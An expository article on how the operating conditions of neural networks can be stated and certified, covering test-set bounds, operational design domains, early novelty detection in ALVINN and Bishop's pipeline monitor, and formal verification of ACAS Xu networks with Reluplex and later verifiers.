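# Certifying what a neural network can do: whether learned systems can state the conditions under which they work

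## What an operating domain is, and why a trained network does not come with one

A system's operating domain is the set of conditions under which it in fact performs as required, whether or not anyone has written them down. Most engineered parts come with these conditions documented. For example, a steel bolt with a load-bearing cross-section of 84 square millimetres, in a steel that yields at 640 newtons per square millimetre, begins to stretch permanently at about 54,000 newtons. A manufacturer who wants a safety factor of two therefore prints 27,000 newtons on the data sheet. This limit follows from the design. Temperature ranges for electronic parts have a similar origin and are easy to enforce with a thermometer. In the position paper *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up*, Ryan and McDermid, two safety engineers at the University of York, describe it as normal for engineers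 to build components to work in a range and for simple sensor checks to show when the surroundings have left it.

Neural networks now find pedestrians in camera images, locate runways and steer vehicles, but they do not come with a statement of the conditions under which they work. A neural network is a function that turns one list of numbers into another, using many adjustable numbers called weights. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers, each between 0 and 255, and the network returns an answer for every such list. Nearly all of those lists would look like static to a person, yet the answer for static has the same form as the answer for a clear road. Ryan and McDermid reproduce a milder case, in which YOLOv5, a widely used object detector, labelled a piece of street art on a building as a bus. The weights can be inspected, but no known calculation turns them into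 a list of the roads and weather conditions in which the answers are right.

### Training, testing and shift

A trained network does not come with an operating domain because of how its weights are set. To train a network, a developer collects examples, each an input paired with its correct answer. A program runs the network on them, measures how far its outputs are from the correct answers, changes the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. No step specifies the conditions under which the network should work. Daylight influences the weights only if the pictures happen to show it, and no part of the finished network records that they did. The developer also holds back some examples, called the test set, and counts the network's errors on them.

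Using that count to make a claim about the future requires an assumption about where examples come from. The usual one is that they are random draws from a probability distribution over inputs and correct answers, called the training distribution. This distribution is a mathematical stand-in for the sort of examples that were collected, and nobody can write it out for photographs of roads.

Distribution shift is any difference between training and use in the distribution of inputs and correct answers. The review *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a car designed for American roads whose owner imports it to the UK. The other vehicles, the weather and the road layout differ from what the designers expected. Some of the correct answers change too, because the same view of an empty road now means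 the car should drive on the left.

In a covariate shift, the inputs change but the correct answer for a given input does not. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a vision model that learned from daytime images and then has to work at night. The correct label for a pedestrian is the same in the dark, but the network may fail because training shaped its function only around the daytime examples. Its output for dark images is a by-product of that training.

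A semantic shift introduces kinds of object or situation for which the system has no correct answer. For example, a network that sorts road users into cars, cyclists and pedestrians has no correct label for a rider on a horse. Hodge and colleagues use the term more broadly, to include cases where the correct answer for an old input changes, as with the lane in the UK. Deciding whether a single input came from a different distribution is called out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, and it has a large literature.

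### What a test score guarantees

An ordinary test score does carry a guarantee, and quite a strong one. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, sets out the reasoning. Call the distribution D, and let the true error be the probability that the network errs on a fresh draw from D. Nobody can observe the true error. But suppose the weights are fixed and the m test examples are independent draws from D. Then each test example behaves like one toss of a biased coin, which lands on "wrong" with a probability equal to the true error. A misleadingly good run of tosses becomes rapidly less likely as m grows. Hoeffding's inequality, which Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963, puts a figure on this: the chance that the observed error rate falls short of the true one by t or more is at most e^(−2mt²). Set that chance equal to a small number δ and solve for t. With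 probability at least 1 − δ,

true error ≤ test error + √( ln(1/δ) / 2m ).

Suppose a network makes 100 errors on 10,000 test images, and δ = 0.05. The logarithm of 1/δ, or 20, is about 3.00. Dividing by 20,000 gives 0.00015, whose square root is 0.0122. So the true error is at most 1% plus 1.22%, or about 2.2%, with 95% confidence. Langford recommends the exact binomial calculation, which is tighter when errors are rare and gives about 1.2% here. Neither calculation includes the size of the network or the subject of the pictures, so the method works for any classifier.

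The argument requires the developer to settle on the network before seeing the test examples. It fails if the developer tries twenty versions on one test set and keeps the best. The draws must also be independent, which is easy to get wrong with cameras, because ten thousand frames from one drive are not ten thousand independent draws. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, with a network that finds runways in images taken during landing. Pictures of the same runway were so alike that the researchers divided their data by runway instead of by image, so their 1,458 validation images came from only five runways.

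Independent draws from D are what Langford calls the "only unverifiable assumption" of the theory, and the strength of every result rests on it.

When the car drives at night, its inputs come from a different distribution, D′, under which the network has some other error rate. Hoeffding's inequality still holds and the arithmetic is still correct, but they bound the error rate only under D, the distribution the test images came from. The mistake is to assume that the same bound applies under D′. Testing on more images from D does not help. Going from ten thousand images to a million would shrink the margin from 1.22 to 0.12 percentage points, but the error rate under D′ would remain just as unknown.

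A network can fail in deployment even when its test set included the conditions it meets there. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 test images show snow, and the network gets exactly those wrong. Its error rate is 1% and the bound holds, but in a town in midwinter, where every image shows snow, it would get every answer wrong. The bound allows this because it is a marginal guarantee, one that holds on average over all inputs. Only a conditional guarantee, which holds for each input or for each stated kind of input, would have exposed the failure on snow.

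### The domain that people write down

If the network cannot supply its conditions, people have to. They usually do so in an operational design domain (ODD), a term from driving automation for a written description of the conditions a system is designed to work in. SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineering, first published its driving automation vocabulary, J3016, in January 2014. That version used the term "driving modes" for situations such as expressway merging. The revised version, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2016), made "operational design domain" the preferred term for many of these uses. By the time of SAE International's *J3016* (2021), the older phrase was considered too imprecise because it left out many of the conditions that matter. The 2021 definition covers the operating conditions under which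 a system "is specifically designed to function", including limits on weather, place and time of day, and the presence or absence of certain road features. Its examples include a vehicle that operates only within a military base, only in daylight and at no more than 25 mph, and a system for slow traffic on access-controlled freeways in fair weather, with good lane markings and no construction.

The word "designed" is important in the definition because the manufacturer determines the ODD. SAE International notes that the choice may reflect revenue potential or risk management as well as technical limits. The manufacturer also assigns the level of automation, a number from 0 to 5 that describes how driving is divided between person and system, and SAE's position is that no complete set of tests could verify it. An ODD therefore states what the manufacturer intends. It can be narrower than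 the operating domain if the company is cautious or sees no market for driving in rain. It can also be wider, which is dangerous. Under guidance from the University of York, a developer who has defined an ODD still has to show that the vehicle operates safely inside it, detects when the conditions no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state. If the developer cannot show enough safety inside the stated conditions, the guidance suggests restricting them further.

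How closely an ODD can resemble a data sheet depends on the task. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), on railway applications, describes an ODD for images of a part. Domain experts set the acceptable brightness and allowed the part to be rotated by up to 30 degrees either way and displaced by up to 5 millimetres. A program can check all of these conditions. Open roads are harder to specify, and *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) notes that nobody can enumerate every conceivable driving situation.

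Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) point out in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* that listing the parameters is also not enough, because the safe range of one can depend on the values of others. The safe landing speed of an aircraft, for example, depends on the weather and visibility, and experts find such dependencies almost impossible to write down in advance. Christensen and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, therefore build the ODD from recorded data. They give each recorded condition an "affinity" function, which is close to 1 at the recorded point and falls smoothly with distance. A formula combines these functions, and a new condition lies inside the ODD if its combined affinity passes a threshold. They deliberately built the ODD without neural networks, because a learned detector of unfamiliar conditions would have limits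 of its own and need another ODD.

### Three regions that do not coincide

A description built this way covers the region where there are data, but the system may still be wrong in parts of that region. Dario and colleagues therefore distinguish three regions. The ODD is the region people specified in writing. The in-distribution domain is the region the training data occupy. The model scope is the set of inputs on which the network is correct, which is another name for a perception network's operating domain. They call the model scope purely theoretical because drawing it would require the correct answer for every possible input. Two networks trained on the same data can have different model scopes.

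Hodge and colleagues illustrate the gaps with a traffic-sign detector for the European market. A Chinese sign lies outside the ODD, while a rare European sign lies inside it but appears in very few training images. The network may also fail to learn a sign that is in the data, because the developers chose the training settings that gave the best overall score, and those settings worked poorly for that sign.

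Dario and colleagues measured this in a runway detection experiment. They wrote an ODD consisting mainly of a cone of permitted aircraft positions and angles on the approach. Only 64% of the 12,212 synthetic training images in a public dataset lay inside it. They trained a small detector on only those images, then tested it on 2,212 images of 79 other runways, some inside the cone and some outside. Their results divide the test images as follows.

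| Share of all test images | Network right | Network wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the written cone | 63.9% | 15.6% |
| Outside it | 15.9% | 4.6% |

The network's error rates, calculated by row, were about 20% for images inside the cone and about 22% for those outside. The written boundary was therefore almost unrelated to where this network worked. The absolute figures warrant some caution because the researchers used a reduced model and a strict standard for what counts as finding the runway. A better detector would make fewer errors, but its designers would still need a separate argument that the remaining errors fall outside the boundary they drew.

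In the same experiment, the ODD excluded fog, but nothing enforced that condition. The dataset has no information on weather or lighting, so the researchers limited their check of the ODD to the cone, meaning the aircraft's position and tilt. When they added artificial fog to the test images, the recorded positions stayed the same, so the check could not detect it. The share of images with errors rose from 20% to 29% in the thickest fog. It reached 82% under the heaviest image noise, which a faulty camera might produce.

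### Whose description is it?

Ryan and McDermid see a more basic problem than incomplete lists. People describe a domain in terms of fog, rain, road layouts and other road users because those make driving hard for people. The domain of a trained network, they argue, is "based on numerical data arrays", and its boundaries need not match the ones people draw. Fog may have little effect on a particular network, while a pattern of pixels that no driver would notice has a large one. Tightening the written ODD, collecting more data and testing more rare cases will, they say, "plug a few more holes", but this will not fix the mismatch and may make engineers overconfident. Besides the street art, they cite the fatal 2018 collision in Tempe, Arizona, where an automated test car kept changing its classification of a pedestrian pushing a bicycle.

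They propose keeping the human-defined operational design domain (ODD) for designing the system, then examining the finished network to find where it actually works and planning safeguards for the gaps. They would retrain only where a gap is dangerous and nothing else can contain it, partly because each retraining may change where the network works.

The paper offers two anecdotes and no measurements, which is not enough to establish a general mismatch, though later runway figures fit its diagnosis rather well. The remedy is harder to assess. Someone would have to translate the results of the interrogation back into terms such as weather and distance, because a pilot can obey "not in fog" but not a limit defined as a region in a space of 150,528 dimensions. The accuracy of that translation is exactly what is in doubt. Ryan and McDermid say they are unsure how feasible their approach would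 be.

### Three meanings of "certify"

People who speak of certifying a network can mean any of three things, and the differences matter more than the shared word suggests.

To a mathematician, certifying a network means proving that it meets a specification, a precise statement of which outputs are acceptable for which inputs, for every input in a stated set. The proof leaves no residual probability of error and requires no assumption about how often each input occurs. However, someone must define the set in numbers, such as every image that differs from a given image by at most two brightness steps in any pixel. "Every image of a runway" is not a usable definition, because nobody has a formula for the pixel arrays that show a runway.

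A statistician's guarantee is a bound like Hoeffding's. It requires independent examples with correct answers, but no formula defining what a runway looks like. The bound allows the network some errors, has a small chance of being false, and no longer holds if the distribution changes.

When a regulator certifies a system, it examines the evidence and approves the system to operate under stated conditions. In many safety-critical fields the evidence takes the form of a safety case, which Hodge and colleagues describe as documented evidence joined by a structured chain of arguments. Someone must approve the safety case before deployment, and the operator must maintain it for as long as the system runs. It can include a proof or a statistical bound, but also a record of careful engineering that contains neither.

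One paper can use "certification" in different senses within a few lines. Christensen and colleagues prove, among other results, that their procedure always terminates and that, under stated assumptions, the region it draws converges in volume as data accumulate. They also write that the method supports the future certification of AI systems, meaning approval in fields such as aviation. Both claims can be true, but the theorems are about the description of the domain, and an authority would still need evidence that the network performs as required inside it.

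## A driving network of 1992 and a pipeline monitor of 1994 that judged their own inputs

In the early 1990s Dean Pomerleau and Christopher Bishop, working separately, each looked for a number that could be calculated for every new input and would drop when a neural network's answer was likely to be wrong. They both compared the input with the training examples, because they had no written list of conditions to check it against, and counted it as within the network's competence if it resembled those examples.

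Pomerleau worked at Carnegie Mellon University on ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network), a network that steered a test vehicle called Navlab from camera images. A network trained on one kind of road could not drive on every other kind, so he wanted a way to tell, for each image, whether to trust the steering. In *Input Reconstruction Reliability Estimation* (1992), he did this by making the network reconstruct the camera image.

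### Redrawing the road

ALVINN's input image had 30 rows and 32 columns, or 960 numbers. These fed a much smaller layer of hidden units, each of which computed a weighted sum of the 960 numbers and squashed the result into a fixed range. Thirty output units, which stood for steering directions from sharp left to sharp right, took their values from the hidden units alone. The hidden layer therefore acted as a compressed description of the scene. Through training, it came to keep the details most useful for steering, chiefly the position and orientation of road edges and lane markers.

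Pomerleau added a second set of 960 outputs, one for each pixel in the image, and trained the network to reproduce the incoming image on them while it learned to steer. ALVINN now contained an autoencoder, a network that copies its input through a narrow middle layer. Training took about three minutes. A person drove a quarter to half a mile while the camera collected several hundred images, and the person's steering supplied the correct answers.

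On a new stretch of road the program compared the input image I with the reconstruction R, using the correlation coefficient

ρ(I, R) = ( mean(I × R) − mean(I) × mean(R) ) / ( σ_I × σ_R ).

To get mean(I × R), the program multiplies each input number by its counterpart in the reconstruction and averages the 960 products. The two σ terms are the standard deviations of the images. A perfect copy scores 1 and an unrelated picture scores about 0. Pomerleau preferred correlation to an ordinary distance because it ignores differences in overall brightness and contrast, which sometimes occurred between the two images even on familiar roads. He called 1 − ρ the reconstruction error.

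For the main test, Pomerleau used a quarter-mile stretch that began as a single-lane path, passed an intersection and became a two-lane street. The network had learned on one-lane roads. At each point he recorded the reconstruction error and the steering error, which was the difference in curvature between the network's turn and a person's. The two errors had a correlation of 0.92. Both were low on images like those in training and high at the intersection and on the two-lane street.

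This is good evidence that the score responded to the change of road, but weaker evidence that it could sort easy images from hard ones on the same road. If both errors had jumped where the second lane appeared and otherwise fluctuated independently of each other, a jump of about seven times the standard deviation of the fluctuations would be enough to produce a correlation of 0.92, assuming the two stretches were equally long. The test also covered a single short road, so its frames were not independent samples.

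Pomerleau still used the score to control the vehicle's speed, driving faster when the reconstruction was good and slower when it was poor. A sudden rise in reconstruction error also helped the system find its place on a rough map. If the map showed an intersection ahead and the error then jumped, the vehicle had probably reached it. The most ambitious use was to run several networks at once, each trained on one type of road, and steer with whichever reconstructed the current image best. Navlab drove this way on one-, two- and four-lane roads at up to 30 miles per hour. Pomerleau could train each network separately and add it later without retraining the others. Because the score measured each network on an absolute scale, a low score from all of them could indicate that none was suited to the road ahead.

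The idea of subtracting a network's output from its input to reveal what is new predates ALVINN. *A Real-Time Novelty Detector for a Mobile Robot* (2000) describes the best-known example, the Kohonen novelty filter, this way. Pomerleau added a comparison with the errors of a network doing a real task, and a vehicle whose speed depended on the result.

### Why it helped that the network was small

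Pomerleau attributed the method's success to ALVINN's few hidden units and its training on a narrow range of situations, which left it unable to encode arbitrary images faithfully. The steering and the reconstruction both depended on the same hidden units, so a scene that those units could not represent would spoil both outputs. He did not claim that the method would work for every network.

Pomerleau cites a theorem, published by Pierre Baldi and Kurt Hornik in 1989, that makes the reasoning more exact for a simplified network. The network is an autoencoder with one layer of N hidden units and no squashing step, so every calculation is linear. After training, the hidden units represent the first N principal components of the training set, the N directions in which the examples vary most. The reconstruction is the nearest point to the input in the flat space that those directions span, and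 the reconstruction error is the distance between the two. ALVINN's units were not linear, so the theorem applies to it only roughly.

For example, a network with two inputs and one hidden unit might be trained to reproduce (0.2, 0.2), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.9, 0.9), which all lie on the line where the two numbers are equal. The hidden unit only has to store a position on that line. If the network receives (0.2, 0.8), it returns the nearest point on the line, (0.5, 0.5), and the squared error of 0.18 shows that the input is unusual. With a second hidden unit, the network could learn to copy both numbers exactly. If it did, the error for (0.2, 0.8) would be zero and would no longer show that the input is unusual.

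Larger networks move towards that second case. A network that must redraw thousands of different scenes needs many hidden units, and the edges, textures and patches of colour it learns to encode also make up scenes outside its training data. It may redraw a fallen tree as accurately as clear tarmac. This does not improve the steering, because no training example connected a fallen tree with a steering direction. Reconstruction error could then be low even where the steering fails.

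Later work on autoencoders supports this. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting unfamiliar inputs to systems that learn by trial and error, warns that expressive autoencoders sometimes reconstruct such inputs with low error, and that the error should not be treated as a calibrated probability of abnormality. *Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection* (2025) calls the problem "outlier reconstruction" and traces it to the ordinary training objective, which rewards low error on the training examples but has no term that keeps error high elsewhere. The paper proposes training the autoencoder to learn the distribution of the examples, so that error rises as their density falls.

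*Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (2025) also shows that an autoencoder can perfectly reconstruct inputs far from all its training data. This can happen even with a single hidden unit. In the two-number example, the input (100, 100) lies on the line, so the network copies it without error, although no training value exceeded 0.9. In the worst case, such an input scores as at least as normal as every training example. ALVINN's small hidden layer helped, but it could not have guaranteed that the network would reconstruct every strange road poorly.

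The method is still in use. *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection* (2025) calls autoencoders one of the most common learned tools for novelty detection and applies reconstruction error inside a robot's planning loop.

Pomerleau had a different worry: reconstructing the whole image might make the steering worse by forcing the hidden units to encode features irrelevant to steering. He had not seen this in his tests, but suggested that if it happened, steering and reconstruction could use separate hidden units. However, a poor reconstruction was expected to indicate poor steering because both used the same hidden units, and he left open whether the score would still predict errors if they were separated.

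### The density of oil-pipe readings

Bishop started from a problem in industry, where engineers hesitated to install neural networks because they could not show that the outputs would stay reliable in routine use. In *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (1994), he identified novel input data as an important potential source of errors and proposed a way to measure novelty. He had presented the idea at a conference in Amsterdam in September 1993.

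His test case was a pipeline carrying oil, water and gas together. An operator wants to know how much of the flow is oil without opening the pipe. Gamma densitometers send beams of gamma rays through the pipe and measure how much each beam weakens. *Analysis of Multiphase Flows Using Dual-energy Gamma Densitometry and Neural Networks*, which Bishop wrote with G. D. James in 1993, explains that the problem is difficult because the three fluids can arrange themselves in many ways and the flows are hard to model. A neural network can learn from examples how the readings relate to the fraction of each fluid, but it may then receive readings from an arrangement that the examples did not include.

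The case for distrusting it there comes from the error that training minimises. Hodge and Austin, in a 2004 survey of outlier detection, reproduce Bishop's formula. For a network with one output it reads

Error = ∫ [ y(x) − ⟨t|x⟩ ]² p(x) dx + ∫ [ ⟨t²|x⟩ − ⟨t|x⟩² ] p(x) dx.

Here x is an input, y(x) is the network's output, and t is a correct answer from the data. ⟨t|x⟩ is the average correct answer among all cases with input x. The density p(x) is high where training inputs are close together and low where they are sparse.

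The first integral adds up the squared gap between the network's output and the average correct answer at each input, multiplied by the density there. Where the density is a thousand times lower, the same gap adds a thousandth as much to the total. Training therefore puts strong pressure on the network to correct its output where examples are plentiful and almost none where they are rare. The second integral measures how much the correct answers for the same input vary, and changing the weights cannot affect it.

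Bishop's procedure follows from the first integral. The developer estimates p(x) from the training inputs, calculates it for each new input, and treats a low value as a sign that the network is extrapolating and deserves little confidence. One method of estimation, known as Parzen windows, places a small bell-shaped curve on every training input and averages the curves. Suppose the input is a single measurement, the training values are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, and each curve has a standard deviation of 0.1. The estimated density is about 2.9 at 0.5 and about 0.015 at 0.9, roughly 190 times lower. The developer still has to choose the width of the curves and the density below which to stop trusting the network.

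In *On the Relationship Between Bayesian Error Bars and the Input Data Density* (1995), Williams, Qazaz and colleagues, including Bishop, gave some mathematical support to the link between density and confidence. They studied simpler models, whose output is a weighted sum of fixed functions of the input. Limited data leave the weights uncertain, which adds to the variance of the output. They showed that where the density p(x) is high, this added variance can be roughly proportional to 1/p(x). Since an error bar is the square root of a variance, quadrupling the density would roughly halve the part due to uncertain weights. However, the approximation applies where data are plentiful, and a novelty detector has to make its decisions where they are sparse.

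Bishop demonstrated the procedure on the pipeline problem, which suited it unusually well. *EM Optimization of Latent-Variable Density Models* (Bishop, Svensen and Williams, 1995) describes a version of the data in which each example consists of 12 gamma-ray measurements. The 1,000 simulated examples were divided equally among three arrangements of the fluids. Within one arrangement, the fractions of oil and water determine the readings apart from noise, because gas makes up the remainder. So the readings for each arrangement lie close to a two-dimensional sheet. On a ten-by-ten grid covering one sheet, its 333 or so examples average about three per cell, which is enough for a rough map of the density.

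Nobody has a short list of quantities, like the fractions of oil and water, that would pick out road scenes from all possible camera images. Even if each of ALVINN's 960 input numbers could take only two values, there would be about 10^289 possible images, and road scenes would be a minute part of them. Researchers later trained large networks to estimate the probability density of images, but Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that such networks can assign higher density to unfamiliar images than to their training images.

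### Familiar is not the same as reliable

Even an accurate measure of familiarity would not show whether the network's answer is correct. Pomerleau and Bishop both assumed that a network is reliable on familiar inputs and unreliable on unfamiliar ones, so they tried to find the region that the training data occupy and used it in place of the region where the network is correct. Bishop's density does not depend on the answering network, so every novelty score would stay the same if an engineer swapped in a worse network trained on the same readings. ALVINN's reconstruction was more closely tied to the steering because the two shared hidden units, but it too tested only whether an input resembled the training data.

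Suppose a funfair opens beside a one-lane road that ALVINN has learned. The tents and the big wheel fill half the image, and the reconstruction is poor because the hidden units cannot encode them. But the road edges look the same as before, so if the background has little influence on the steering outputs, the network still steers correctly and the vehicle slows down unnecessarily. Similarly, the runway detector of Dario and colleagues did almost as well outside its training cone as inside it.

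A familiar input that gets a wrong answer is more dangerous than an unfamiliar one, because it triggers no warning. If the training drives pass the same fork a hundred times, and the driver goes left fifty times and right fifty times, the fork becomes as familiar as any image in the data, with a high density and a good reconstruction. But a network with a single steering output, trained on squared error, minimizes that error by averaging the recorded answers, which would steer the car straight ahead, into the ground between the two roads.

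The second integral in Bishop's formula covers this danger, since it measures how much the correct answers for the same input differ. His novelty score leaves it out because the score uses only p(x). *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey of systems that may decline to answer, accordingly separates novelty rejection from ambiguity rejection. Both can be supported by a joint model of inputs and correct answers. However accurate its density estimate, a model of the inputs alone cannot detect the fork, because it contains no record that the driver turned both ways.

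## Aircraft collision avoidance and balancing controllers: proofs over every input in a stated range

Pomerleau and Bishop scored each input as it arrived, but a good score did not ensure a good answer. For some small networks, a program can prove before the system is used that the output will be acceptable for every input in a stated range. This is possible when the inputs are a few physical measurements and someone can write down which outputs are acceptable. The guarantee is conditional on the input being in that range, so it still holds if the distribution of inputs shifts within it.

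Much of the research on such proofs uses one set of networks, which choose turns for a drone that might hit another aircraft. They come from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, the unmanned-aircraft version of a collision avoidance system called ACAS X. Its designers had computed the best advice for a very large number of situations and stored it in a table of more than two gigabytes. That was a lot of memory for certified aircraft hardware, so they trained neural networks to reproduce the table in less than three megabytes. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presented a method for proving statements about these networks.

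### Five measurements, five scores

The prototype has 45 networks, one for each combination of five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network takes five numbers: the distance ρ to the other aircraft (the intruder), the angle θ between the drone's heading and the intruder's position, the intruder's heading ψ relative to the drone's, and the two speeds, v_own and v_int. It returns five scores, one for "clear of conflict" (no turn needed) and four for weak and strong turns to the left and right, at 1.5 and 3 degrees per second. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score.

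Six layers with 300 units in total connect the inputs to the scores. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the layer before it, adds a constant to get z, and applies the rectified linear unit function, ReLU(z) = max(0, z). ReLU keeps z if it is positive and otherwise returns zero.

Engineers had earlier tested ACAS X in 1.5 million simulated encounters. But the five inputs vary continuously, and no number of simulations can rule out a bad answer somewhere between the tested points. Katz and colleagues therefore wrote ten properties as exact specifications. In words, the third is that if the intruder is close, almost straight ahead and flying towards the drone, "clear of conflict" is never the best-scoring advisory. In symbols, with distances in feet, angles in radians and speeds in feet per second:

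1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980, v_int ≥ 960

⟹ min(s_WL, s_WR, s_SL, s_SR) < s_COC.

Here s_COC is the score for "clear of conflict" and the other four are the scores for the turns.

### A proof small enough to do by hand

A network with two inputs and two ReLU units is enough to show how such a proof works:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂)

y = h₁ − h₂ + 0.75

The claim is that y is positive whenever x₁ is between 1 and 2 and x₂ is between 0 and 1. The simplest method, interval bounds, carries ranges through the network one layer at a time. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between 1 and 3, and so does h₁. The sum x₁ − 2x₂ lies between −1 and 2, so h₂ lies between 0 and 2. This gives a lower bound on y of 1 − 2 + 0.75 = −0.25. Because the bound is below zero, the method fails to prove the claim, even though no input in the range makes y negative.

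It failed because the calculation took x₁ to be 1 in the first unit and 2 in the second, but no input has both values. Splitting the range in half reduces this discrepancy. If x₁ is between 1 and 1.5, then h₁ is at least 1 and h₂ is at most 1.5, so y is at least 0.25. If x₁ is between 1.5 and 2, then h₁ is at least 1.5 and h₂ is at most 2, so y is again at least 0.25. The two halves cover the whole range, so these few additions prove the claim for all of the infinitely many inputs in it.

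We can also split on the units instead of the inputs. The first unit is always on, because its sum is never below 1. If the second is off, then h₂ = 0 and y = x₁ + x₂ + 0.75, which is at least 1.75. If the second is on, then h₂ = x₁ − 2x₂ and y = 3x₂ + 0.75, which is at least 0.75. The exact minimum is therefore 0.75, and finding it takes only two easy linear problems.

### How Reluplex searches for a counterexample

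Reluplex applies the second idea to 300 units. It combines a property's input ranges with the opposite of the desired conclusion, then searches for values that satisfy all the constraints at once. For the third property, it searches for an input in the stated ranges that gives "clear of conflict" the lowest score. If there is none, the property holds.

The connections between layers are linear equations. Only the ReLU step is nonlinear, and each unit is either on, with its output equal to its sum, or off, with an output of zero. Once every unit's state is fixed, the remaining problem is linear, and the simplex method, a standard algorithm from the 1940s, solves it efficiently. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ possible on/off patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Katz and colleagues also proved that checking properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method avoids this kind of growth in the worst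 case.

They avoided most of the patterns by putting off each decision for as long as possible:

1. The solver gives every unit two variables, one for the sum and one for the output, and starts with provisional values that may break the ReLU rule.
2. It uses simplex steps to move any variable that is outside its permitted range back inside.
3. It then picks a unit whose output does not match its sum and corrects one of the two. This may push other variables out of range, so it returns to step 2.
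4. If the same unit has needed correction five times, the solver splits the problem into one branch where the unit is on and one where it is off.
5. Along the way it tightens the ranges of the variables. This often settles the state of other units without a split, and if a variable's lower limit rises above its upper limit, the branch contains no solution and the solver closes it.

The search ends when it finds a set of values that satisfies every rule, which is a counterexample, or when it has ruled out every branch, which is a proof that none exists. It often had to split on only about a tenth of the units.

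### What the first proofs found

The third property applied to 42 of the networks, and Reluplex proved it for all of them in 28,156 seconds, or about 11 minutes per network. Another property limits the "clear of conflict" score when the intruder is far away and much slower than the drone. Reluplex proved that limit for 41 networks, taking an average of 2.7 hours each, and ran out of time on the other four. It also ran out of time on the only property that covered the full range of all five measurements. The range in the third property is about one forty-millionth of that full range by volume.

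Two properties were false. One required the network to choose "weak left" or "clear of conflict" when the intruder was behind the drone with a large vertical separation and the previous advisory was "weak left". After 11 hours, Reluplex found an input for which the network chose a different advisory. This confirmed a disagreement with the original table that had also appeared in simulations, and the plan was to retrain the network.

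The other false property was that "clear of conflict" should never have the worst score when the intruder is distant and slow. It failed on 35 of the 36 networks tested. The networks strongly favour repeating the previous advisory, and on reflection this behaviour was acceptable, so the fault was in the specification. People had written down a requirement they did not really want, even though the networks had only five inputs, all of which any pilot would understand.

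These results also fall short of mathematical proof because Reluplex used ordinary computer arithmetic for speed, and that arithmetic rounds numbers. Katz and colleagues monitored the accumulated error and rebuilt the equations when it grew too large, but they acknowledge that this does not guarantee correct results.

### Straight lines instead of cases

Later tools mostly avoid case-splitting by using better bounds. In the two-unit example, the sum in the second unit, call it z, runs from −1 to 2. Over that range, the straight line ⅔(z + 1) is never below ReLU(z), so it can replace h₂ in a lower bound for y:

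y ≥ x₁ + x₂ − ⅔(x₁ − 2x₂ + 1) + 0.75 = ⅓x₁ + 7⁄3 x₂ + 1⁄12.

The right-hand side is smallest when x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, where it equals about 0.42, and this proves the claim without any splitting. The interval method did not use the fact that both units receive the same x₁, whereas here x₁ stays in the formula and most of it cancels.

This technique is called linear bound propagation. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains how α,β-CROWN, a leading tool, uses it. If the bound for a range of inputs is inconclusive, the tool cuts the range into smaller boxes, where the lines fit more closely, and recomputes the bound for each one. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of boxes at once.

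Verifiers have improved rapidly since 2017. An annual competition, VNN-COMP, runs them on the same problems. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report 8 teams and 16 main sets of problems in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report 13 tools and 24 main sets in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu queries, including those Reluplex could not settle, with a limit of 116 seconds per query. The first 45 queries in the list of run times appear to test the property that took Reluplex 2.7 hours per network. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, proved each of them in under three seconds, though on newer hardware.

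α,β-CROWN won the 2026 competition, settling 3,164 of the 3,373 main queries. These are some of its results:

| Network | Weights | Input numbers | Proved | Counterexample | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 each | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.7 million | 2,700–12,000 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
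| Image classifier for 200 categories | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The number of weights is a poor predictor of difficulty. Queries about the largest network caused no difficulty, while many about tiny transformers remained unresolved. However, the rows are not equally hard. Some VGG-16 queries let only one pixel change, and the people who proposed the transformer problems had removed those that a simple method could already prove.

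A proof can also be wrong if the program that produced it has a bug. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect or as lacking a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN gave one such answer, and Agate gave 955 after a late bug corrupted its counterexamples. The runner-up, Vibecheck, gave none, although its developers built it in two months with an AI coding agent. The organisers include problems with known answers to catch such faults, and in the longer term they want verifiers to output proofs that a separate program can check.

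### Correct advice and a collision anyway

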